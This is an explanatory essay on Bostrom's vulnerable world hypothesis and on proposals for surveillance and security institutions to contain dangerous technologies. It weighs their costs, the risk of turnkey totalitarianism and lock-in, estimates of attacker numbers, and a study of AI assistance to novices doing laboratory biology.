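# Surveillance and Security Institutions as a Means of Containing Dangerous Technologies, and the Risk of Lock-in

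## What would a central system for containing dangerous technologies look like?

A central system for containing dangerous technologies is an institution, or several under one direction, with the job of finding out who is preparing a catastrophe and the power to stop them. Narrow versions already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors visit nuclear plants, weigh the plutonium and compare the result with the operator's records. The broadest version, which has only been proposed, would watch nearly everyone on earth all the time in case somebody starts to build a weapon.

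How much surveillance a central system needs depends largely on the physics of the technology it is meant to contain. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard and expensive to make, so inspectors can address much of the danger by accounting for the material, without watching the rest of the population. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom (2019) asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Inspectors would have had no scarce material to track, and a state that wanted to prevent explosions would have had to watch people instead.

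### Terms

Containment means keeping anyone from building, obtaining or using a technology in ways that cause catastrophe. Bostrom sets the threshold for catastrophe at an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (today, more than 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP lasting over a decade. He chose a threshold below extinction because he wanted to know how bad the alternative to drastic controls must be to outweigh reasonable objections to them.

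A system is centralised when one body holds the data, makes the decisions or has the power to act, even if it does not have all three. For example, the IAEA gathers data from around the world, but it cannot arrest anyone or seize plutonium. When it finds a breach, it can report it to the UN Security Council, where governments decide what to do.

Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people, objects or places in order to act on it, which includes weighing plutonium. Ubiquitous surveillance is the continuous monitoring of nearly everyone, rather than of named suspects or particular materials or sites. A security institution is a body that can use coercion, or call on others to use it, to prevent serious harm, such as a police force, an intelligence service or an inspectorate that can shut a laboratory.

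Ordinary police forces catch some offenders, and the prospect of punishment deters many others. Preventive policing, in Bostrom's sense, is much harder because it would have to prevent highly illegal acts with extremely high reliability, including acts by people whom no punishment deters.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that is very likely to last for a very long time once reached, whatever people later want. It isn't necessarily bad, and a permanent end to slavery would qualify. The worry here is that a system of control could outlast both its purpose and any means of removing it. This is hard to design away because containing a permanent danger calls for a permanent institution.

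### Where the idea came from

Proposals for a central authority date back to the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who built it wanted international control of atomic energy after the war, but governments paid them little attention. The mathematician von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* that technology had outgrown the space available on earth, and he doubted that any authority could safely ban the dangerous parts. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who expected machines the size of molecules, proposed "active shields" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These defensive machines would find and disable hostile ones, much as an immune system deals with germs. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* now uses the term "multipolar active shields". The novelist Brin (1998) assumed in *The Transparent Society* that tiny cameras would spread, and called for "reciprocal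 transparency", under which citizens would also watch those watching them. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called on researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). The British astronomer Martin Rees put civilisation's chances of surviving the century at no better than even in *Our Final Century* (2003), partly because a small group or even one person might soon be able to kill vast numbers of people, deliberately or by mistake. Bostrom combined these worries in the vulnerable world hypothesis, which claims that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

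### Four choices that separate the proposals

People who argue about "surveillance" in this context are often arguing about quite different machinery. Four design choices account for most of the differences.

A central system could watch materials such as plutonium, sites such as laboratories, computers such as the data centres that train AI systems, or people. Watching only materials, sites or computers works only if a dangerous project needs something scarce. Biotechnology may still have such a requirement. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that customers no longer buy their own machines. Where the ingredients are already widely available, controlling materials achieves little, and the system has to watch people instead. Close enough surveillance of people would also cover most of the other targets, and an authority that could see every screen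 and keyboard would not need to break encryption.

A central system could operate at the national, alliance or global level. A national system is the easiest to build, since states already have police and courts. An alliance can work if its members together control a scarce input. The argument for a global system is that containment is only as strong as its weakest member. Von Neumann pointed out that useful techniques are closely related to harmful ones, and that the harmful ones have military uses. Whoever breaks a ban therefore gains an advantage over those who keep it, so a ban would need worldwide enforcement. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about a pathogen that one person could use to kill billions. A state that refused to control its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, would endanger other states as a failed state does when it shelters pirates. In his scheme, national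 police would still do most of the daily work, and the global body would compel states that otherwise refused to take part.

A central surveillance system could run constantly or stand by until needed. A full network would take many years to build, but warning of a threat might come only hours or days ahead. For example, a laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might explain how to kill with it the following week. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He also quotes an objection from the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there when a worse government took power, and the network would be difficult to dismantle. Bostrom calls this risk "turnkey totalitarianism",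 because a later ruler would only have to switch on a system that had been built for limited use.

IAEA inspectors can judge much of the data themselves, with help from instruments, because there are few nuclear sites. Nobody could staff a system that way if it watched billions of people. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" (a reference to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell), each person wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and forwards only suspicious moments to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about US$140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP. That is still about a trillion dollars a year, and the figure illustrates what falling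 prices might allow; it is not based on a costed design.

People other than officials could also watch. Christian Sauvé, reviewing *The Transparent Society*, sums up Brin's argument by comparing two cities with cameras in every public place. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other anyone can, and there are cameras inside the police stations as well. The hardware is nearly identical, but the balance of power between citizens and police is very different, so who has access to the data matters a good deal, as does who interprets it.

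| System | What it watches | Level | Constant or standby | Who judges the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA nuclear inspection (in operation) | Nuclear materials and sites | Global, for states that accept inspection | Constant | People, with instruments |
| DNA synthesis by a few monitored firms (Bostrom) | Suppliers, and through them their orders | Left open | Constant | Left open |
| Home cameras that need a warrant (Sanchez's thought experiment) | People at home | National | Standby | People, after a warrant |
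| High-tech Panopticon (Bostrom) | Nearly everyone | National systems, with global pressure on states that refuse | Constant | Software first, then human officers |

A system that covers more of the world is not necessarily more intrusive. The IAEA works across most of the world, but few people outside the nuclear industry have ever had to deal with it. Sanchez's cameras would cover only one country but would be in every home there. An objection to "global control" may therefore miss the more oppressive system, and an objection to "surveillance" may also apply to inspectors who weigh nuclear material.

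### Necessary, effective, worthwhile

The debate over containment often conflates the claims that the world needs strong central institutions for it, that such institutions would work, and that they would be worth their dangers. Each claim can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next.

Bostrom argues that very strong preventive policing and global governance are necessary for a general ability to survive whatever technology emerges. He does not say that every particular danger calls for them. For biotechnology, he would start with much smaller steps, such as background checks on laboratory staff, better tracking of equipment and stricter rules on whom suppliers may sell to, though he warns that these cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a time. His argument also relies on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which he considers an open question,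 though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. By his own account, the reason it gives for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

Von Neumann thought, roughly, that a ban on dangerous technology could be necessary and still fail. He believed nobody could "separate the lions from the lambs". *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes this passage at length. He had seen from military secrecy that such separations last perhaps half a decade. A ban would have to last much longer and hold everywhere, and the only authority able to enforce it would be so far-reaching and perfect that its existence would mean the world had already solved its international problems. He therefore put his hopes in a long series of small, correct decisions, and in new political forms that he did not try to describe.

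The argument about perfection is strong against a permanent worldwide ban but much weaker against a temporary one. Clancy observes that a delay of several years, which von Neumann seems to have thought possible, could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close, because AI might bring defences that do not exist today. An imperfect system may be enough if it has to hold only until a defence arrives, but if no defence is possible, it has to hold indefinitely, and von Neumann's pessimism applies in full.

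Surveillance of people also raises practical doubts. According to Bostrom, whether it works depends on how long an attacker needs to prepare, whether anyone can observe the preparations, and whether they look different from things people ought to be free to do. Police have a chance of stopping someone who needs months and unusual equipment to make a weapon, but very little chance if the work takes an afternoon and resembles cooking, however many cameras they have. Surveillance may therefore be least reliable against the dangers that provide the strongest reason for watching everyone.

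Even a necessary and effective system could do more harm than good. Bostrom lists some of the risks: it could protect despots from rebellion, leave no one able to hide from an intolerant majority, or give power to a world government that falls into bad hands and never allows an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks, so the paper is not a plea for the Panopticon. He claims to have found a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh.

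Bostrom's argument also leaves open what kind of institution would contain dangerous technologies. He notes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Such a power could contain dangerous technologies as well as a treaty organisation with elected overseers could. Most people would prefer the treaty organisation for reasons such as consent, accountability and the chance to undo a mistake, which an argument based only on the need for containment doesn't address.

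## Why might a dangerous invention require watching everyone?

Bostrom's case for watching everyone rests on the possibility of a weapon that almost anyone could make from common materials. Its strength depends on whether such a weapon is possible, whether milder measures could deal with it, and how much warning the world would get.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. European ships and weapons came close to being one for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, though those peoples had not invented them. A society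 that drew a black ball would be stuck with it, since "we can invent but we cannot un-invent".

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear physics. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, and while walking he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what Szilard could have done if an atomic bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery.

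Secrecy would probably have failed. If Szilard had asked other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, few would have listened, and telling them would have spread the secret. Suppose he and Albert Einstein had then persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The government could not have explained the ban without revealing the secret. Some of the physicists who lost their jobs would have worked out the reason, and scientists in other countries would have made the same discovery.

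The government could also have tried to remove the ingredients by banning glass and seizing batteries, but pieces of glass would have remained for years, and a civilisation can hardly give up metal. Bostrom expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the authorities would have imposed harsh punishments for possession, perhaps execution on the spot, and used paid informants, frequent raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make sheet glass and electricity.

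Surveillance therefore appears in Bostrom's story whether or not anyone plans for it. Either a state designs the system in advance, or frightened governments improvise one after the first explosions. This makes the case for planning look strong, but it follows from physics that Bostrom stipulated, and the story is not evidence that such an invention exists.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He gives that name to a world order with three features, all of which he sees today:

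- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
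- People and governments have diverse motives. Many of them act largely for money, power, status or convenience. A few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Anarchy in this sense is a matter of degree, and it exists both between and within states. States have no dependable authority above them, and even well-run states cannot fully control their people, so murders still happen in countries that try hard to prevent them.

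Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization could avoid catastrophe by leaving the semi-anarchic condition, or somebody could end the period of vulnerability by inventing an affordable defence. If no defence is possible and society keeps its technology, the vulnerability is permanent.

Bostrom's threshold for devastation excludes almost everything that people now call a catastrophe. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half of the 15 per cent of the world's population that he requires. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by about 15 per cent or less, far short of his 50 per cent, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were insignificant by this standard. The usual debate about privacy and terrorism is therefore only loosely related to Bostrom's argument. A surveillance programme that is not worthwhile against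 ordinary terrorism might still be worthwhile against a black ball, and success against ordinary terrorists would not show that the programme could stop a black ball from causing devastation.

### Four ways a technology could devastate civilisation

Bostrom divides vulnerabilities into four types, according to who does the damage and why.

In a type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes"), a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more damage per attack can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and Bostrom doubts that this would count. If the same five people could make a germ in that time that would kill billions after a single release, it would count, because only one group in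 the world would have to succeed. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so the motive isn't purely hypothetical.

If each attack destroys only one city, devastation takes hundreds of attackers, but they need not know of one another. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any punishment. One in a million of the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 is 7,700. Bostrom calls for "extremely high reliability" in stopping attacks. If each of these people made one attempt and a single success were enough to cause devastation, police would have to stop each attempt with a probability of about 99.9986 per cent to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all.

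In a type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), the danger comes from a few powerful actors, usually states, that have strong incentives to cause destruction. During the Cold War, each superpower came to have weapons that could survive an attack, notably missiles on submarines that were hard to find, so striking first offered little advantage. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and one nuclear explosion could disable other warheads over a much wider area. Whichever side struck first would then have survived relatively unharmed, or might have believed it would, and mutual fear could have started a war. He suggests that a race to develop superintelligent machines could create a vulnerability of this type if a leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

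In a type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming"), a great many people or firms each have a reason to do slight damage, and the total devastates civilisation even if none of them could do so alone. In Bostrom's example, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, and the world faces warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. People would still have ordinary reasons to drive cars and cut down trees.

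In a type-0 vulnerability ("surprising strangelets"), responsible people cause a disaster by accident. They go ahead with a technology that carries a hidden risk because they believe its benefits outweigh its harms. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but calculations can be wrong, as they were for the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute. Both did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons.

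| Type and example | Who does the damage | Does it need extreme preventive policing? | Does it need strong global governance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups with destructive motives | Yes | Yes, if some states will not police their own people (it then needs both) |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | A few states or other powerful actors | No, and domestic surveillance may worsen it | Yes |
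| 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many people with ordinary motives | Usually not, because authorities can penalise polluters afterwards | Yes, if states would otherwise leave the effort to others |
| 2b, "runaway mob" | A mob that kills anyone who refuses to join | Possibly | Only if some states will not act (it then needs both) |
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | Responsible people who make a mistake | No; caution and better testing may help | Not by definition, since coordinated actors would also have gone ahead |

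Watching everyone is central only to containing type 1 vulnerabilities. It is needed for type 2b in unusual cases, such as Bostrom's "runaway mob" or an invention that made organised crime far more powerful.

Domestic surveillance may make type 2a worse. A state with perfect control of its territory can still launch its missiles, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Better surveillance could help states check that others were keeping to an arms treaty. But he finds it equally plausible that, without reliable ways to resolve international disputes, stronger domestic control would create or aggravate vulnerabilities of this type. In a footnote, he considers rulers who might kill much of their own population once an AI police force could suppress revolt and robots could replace the workers,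 though he expects such rulers would often have less reason to do so.

The order in which surveillance and global governance develop matters. Bostrom sees states moving faster towards national surveillance than towards global governance. A world that developed surveillance without global governance might be safer from lone attackers but more exposed to war.

### Why milder measures are only partial remedies

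Giving up technological development altogether would mean stopping inventive activity nearly everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more favourable to avoiding particular lines of work. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for easier access to weapons material. He also recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences arrive first, or at least soon after. This requires some idea of which technologies are dangerous, so he modifies the urn by giving the balls different textures, which provide clues to their colour before anyone draws them. Even then, the approach cannot solve a lasting vulnerability in which defence is much harder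 than attack.

Changing people's motives would do little against type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. For example, suppose that 7,700 people would attack, and that the number needed for devastation could be anything from 1 to 7,700, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group to 3,850 would prevent devastation only if the number needed were above 3,850. The chance of that is log 2 divided by log 7,700, or about 8 per cent. If one attacker is enough, the group would have to be reduced to zero.

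Motives matter more where the dangerous actors are few. A first strike would be much less worrying if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. For type 2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half the world. Making people altruistic enough to resist any saving below 2 per cent would help only with technologies whose private benefit fell between those two figures.

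Secrecy fails when someone else can make the same discovery, and a secret gets harder to keep as more people know it. If 100 physicists each had an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing, the probability that all stayed silent would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Publicly trying to keep something secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom thinks this may have happened when scientists argued over whether to publish certain studies of avian flu.

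Restricting materials cannot stop a weapon made from common ones, but it can sometimes give governments time to prepare a more lasting response. A new biological technique might depend on specialist laboratories for several years, and closer screening of their staff would reduce the risk during that period. Without global coordination, though, a determined attacker could look for a country with laxer rules. Deterrence would also fail to stop some members of the apocalyptic residual, who would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught.

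Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls has to include intercepting the act itself. He tests the remedies largely one at a time and shows that none covers every case, which leaves open how much of the danger they would remove together. A government that wanted protection only from the most likely black balls could accept all of his criticisms and still choose a package of partial measures.

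### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, which uses neck-worn tags, software and human officers, would be hard to escape. People could take off the tag only where other sensors could cover them, which would include most buildings and vehicles. Anyone who continued a forbidden activity after repeated warnings could be arrested. Bostrom calls the device a "freedom tag" and the officers' 24-hour workplaces "patriot monitoring stations". He chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system.

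The design includes protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and the system can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Software and human overseers also monitor the officers. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymized version of a suspicious clip, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least ten of the citizens vote for further investigation. A much smaller version of the scheme would tag only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". That would be cheaper and less intrusive, but it would miss anyone the authorities had no reason to suspect.

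Bostrom's cost estimate for the Panopticon is below 1 per cent of world GDP on one measure but above it on another. At US$140 a head, the system would cost about $1.08 trillion a year for 7.7 billion people. The World Bank put world GDP in 2019 at $133 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries, so the share would have been about 0.8 per cent. At market exchange rates, world GDP was only about $87.6 trillion, according to the World Bank data in IndexMundi's *World*, and the share rises to 1.2 per cent. To stay below 1 per cent at market rates, the system would have to cost less than about $114 a head. Purchasing power parity is a reasonable basis for estimating the cost of local officers, while market rates are better for chips and cameras, which countries buy from one another.

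The $140 is a hypothetical price, and it would pay for very little human judgement. If one officer on duty covered 1,000 people, their contributions would total $140,000 a year. Staffing that post day and night takes at least four full-time workers, so each could receive at most about $35,000, with nothing left for tags, computers or police. The software would therefore have to handle almost everything on its own. Bostrom also suggests that the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many forms of crime, but this depends on the system working as described, and he does not estimate the savings.

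He describes two ways a society might come to accept such a system. People might adopt one convenient monitoring device after another until full surveillance was only a small step away. Or a disaster might frighten governments into building the system quickly. In the easy nukes scenario, he expects that once a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support a policy that jailed a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The tags might seem less harsh than such a policy. If a danger came without such obvious warnings, however, the political will to build the system might never develop.

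### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that the world would act in time if it waited until a black ball came into view. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger. By getting rid of most of their weapons, they could have reduced it substantially and saved a great deal of money (the arms race cost more than ten trillion dollars). But several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, is a more encouraging case.

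International agreements are slow even when the stakes are clear. Governments have to understand the problem, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. Safeguards might even have to be in place before everyone could see the danger, either because the evidence left room for denial or because experts could not explain the threat without teaching people how to carry it out.

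Surveillance has a similar problem, since a Panopticon would take years to build and there might be only days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers having a system on standby. A world capable of extremely effective preventive policing would no longer meet one part of his definition of the semi-anarchic condition, even if it made little use of that capacity.

A standby system has practical weaknesses. Someone would have to notice the dangerous discovery and switch the system on before an attacker finished preparing. It would also be hard to know whether a system that had mostly been switched off could meet the extreme standard of reliability that type 1 demands. Regular full-scale tests could help show this, but they would keep the system running more of the time.

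Julian Sanchez illustrated the political danger with an example about home cameras. It appears in the Cato Institute's *A Reply to Epstein & Pilon on NSA's Metadata Program* (June 2013), in which Sanchez disagreed with two fellow libertarians who had defended the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records. A columnist praised the reply the next day in Salon's *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013), and Bostrom later used the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for the same risk.

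Bostrom quotes Sanchez's warning but omits one clause. Sanchez asked whether a surveillance system tilts the balance too far towards government control, "whether or not we have problems with the current use of that system". The omission does not distort his meaning, because the camera example makes the same point, but the clause makes it clearer that years of good behaviour would not answer the objection. Sanchez also remarked that officials who misuse secret surveillance do not tend to publicise it. Citizens might therefore find it hard to confirm that a standby system was not in use.

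Bostrom accepts that a standby system could make oppression more likely. He suggests that designers could divide control and limit what each party sees, which he calls "structured transparency". He also argues that building a surveillance system might reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. A well-intentioned government could build a relatively safe system in calm times, which might pre-empt a more dangerous one that a less scrupulous government would otherwise build in a crisis. Even if the risk did rise, he thinks it might be worth accepting for protection against type-1 threats.

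The pre-emption argument works only if the early system takes the place of the later one. A government in a crisis could instead take over the existing network, remove its safeguards and expand it, saving years of work. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that even a system that worked as intended might inspire others to build versions without its democratic protections. He presents pre-emption as a possibility and gives no historical example of it.

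### How much Bostrom claims

In a later version of the argument, Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe again left open whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson doubts even the weaker claim that changing technology is making the world more vulnerable. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has not yet seen data showing such a trend.

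Bostrom gives only a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, one that other considerations could outweigh, so he is not recommending the Panopticon. He acknowledges saying "almost nothing" about the potential downsides, partly because they are already well known, and warns readers not to infer that he thinks them weak. His critics sometimes miss this. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay arguing against him, described his plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". When a reader objected in the comments, the essay's author admitted to having been "a little sloppy" with the language.

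He does see a reason to have the ability to suppress, very reliably, acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. That ability is also narrower than general state power. The argument does not support surveillance for other purposes, except where it would help create that ability.

Nick Bostrom said in a Gulan Media interview, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from a stage at which they might make civilisation vulnerable to destruction. If a Panopticon would take many years to build, there may not be enough time to build one before then.

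## Are such inventions likely, and could defences cope with them?

The case for watching everyone applies only if some future invention lets a few people devastate civilisation and ordinary defences cannot stop them. Nobody can check in advance whether such an invention is coming, but researchers can split the danger into parts and look for evidence on each.

### People, means and defences

The danger from individuals and small groups is roughly the product of three quantities: how many people would try to cause mass destruction, what share of them could, and how much harm each attack would do after defences had reduced it.

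At one would-be attacker per million people, the low end of Bostrom's guess, the world today would have about 8,000. If one in 10,000 of those had the means, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.8. Even though that is below one, the probability that at least one capable attacker exists would be 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55 per cent, if people's chances of having the means are independent.

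| Share of the 8,000 who have the means | Expected number of capable attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 8 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 55 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | More than 99.9 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | Practically certain |
| All of them | 8,000 | Certain |

These figures also apply only to a single moment. If a new group of 8,000 replaced the old one every ten years, there would be five groups in half a century. If one in 10,000 had the means, the expected number of capable attackers would rise from 0.8 to 4, and the chance of at least one would be 98 per cent. A world can therefore tolerate a much smaller share of people with the means if it has to survive a vulnerability indefinitely than if it has to survive it for only a few years.

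Halving the number of people who would try to attack reduces the expected number of attackers as much as halving the share who could. In practice, the share with the means matters more because it could change by a much larger factor. If Bostrom's guess about motive is wrong by a factor of ten, there are 800 or 80,000 would-be attackers instead of 8,000. A single discovery could take the share with the means from practically nobody to practically everybody. No group other than a state is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon, but Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario produces thousands of attackers because he stipulates that everyone has the means.

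Multiplying the quantities assumes that they are independent, which they probably aren't. People who have spent ten years training as virologists may have more to lose than the average person, which would make capable attackers rarer than the table suggests. But a group with money can recruit the skills it lacks. Motive also depends on the weapon. An extortionist might threaten to destroy a city, but would gain nothing from a germ that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to pay.

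### Who would want to do it?

Bostrom bases his figure for motive on a general argument, not on a survey or a count of attackers. He argues that people are so varied that almost any action, however cruel or self-defeating, will be chosen by a small fraction of them. Their reasons might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusions or curiosity. Malicious hackers, he notes, already show many of these motives, though he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would attack a computer network. He also expects the first attack to make the idea familiar and so attract imitators.

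The historical record offers some evidence that people have the motive for mass destruction, but very little evidence of how many do. Bostrom believes that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo would probably have used the nuclear and biological weapons they sought. Aum released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody. Despite its money, laboratories and trained scientists, it lacked the means to cause a biological catastrophe. Both examples are organisations, so they provide little evidence of how many individuals would act alone. People who would like to destroy a city but see no way of doing it leave almost no trace, so the record could understate their number.

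Bostrom says little about who belongs to his "apocalyptic residual". In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that researchers should find out. He objects to treating the group as fixed, because experiences turn people into members and might turn them back. He hypothesises that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the earth.

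If he is right, surveillance could create some of the attackers it is supposed to catch. Ćirković describes a vicious circle in which more monitoring leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so makes the world more vulnerable. Surveillance would still reduce the danger if it stopped more attackers than it created. A system that stopped 90 per cent of attackers would do so unless it made them ten times as numerous, but one that stopped half would lose its benefit if it doubled their number.

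The evidence for the effect is thin. A novel can only suggest a hypothesis, and in this one the astrophysicist's chief ally is an American billionaire radicalised by environmental ideology. The two real groups are mixed evidence, since Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan and al-Qaeda's best-known leaders came from authoritarian Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Ćirković's more modest recommendation, to study what makes people want mass destruction, does not depend on his hypothesis. Bostrom's objection that halving the residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk still applies to such research. Ćirković replies that even this reduction would give more time, and that many attacks probably need several people working together.

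### Is AI giving more people the means?

Many researchers fear that AI models might spread the means of biological attack by supplying the expertise that most would-be attackers lack. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This does not show that a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work, which takes practical skill as well as knowledge.

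Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that researchers use to deliver genes. Nobody taught the participants the tasks, and the AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

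Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The difference is too small to mean anything, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit from AI. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that included 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to finish. The forecasts were too high for both groups, so the forecasters overrated beginners as well as AI.

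The smaller results slightly favour AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the others did. AI was much less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

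Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a 95 per cent range from 0.69 to 2.35. As an illustration, if AI increased the share of would-be attackers with the means by the same factor, the expected number in the example above would rise from 0.8 to about 1.1, or to 1.9 at the top of the range. That increase is smaller than the uncertainty about motive, and far smaller than the jump to 8,000 that an easy weapon would bring.

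The trial was easier than a real attack because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But the trial may understate the current danger, since participants used models from mid-2025 and developers have released considerably stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

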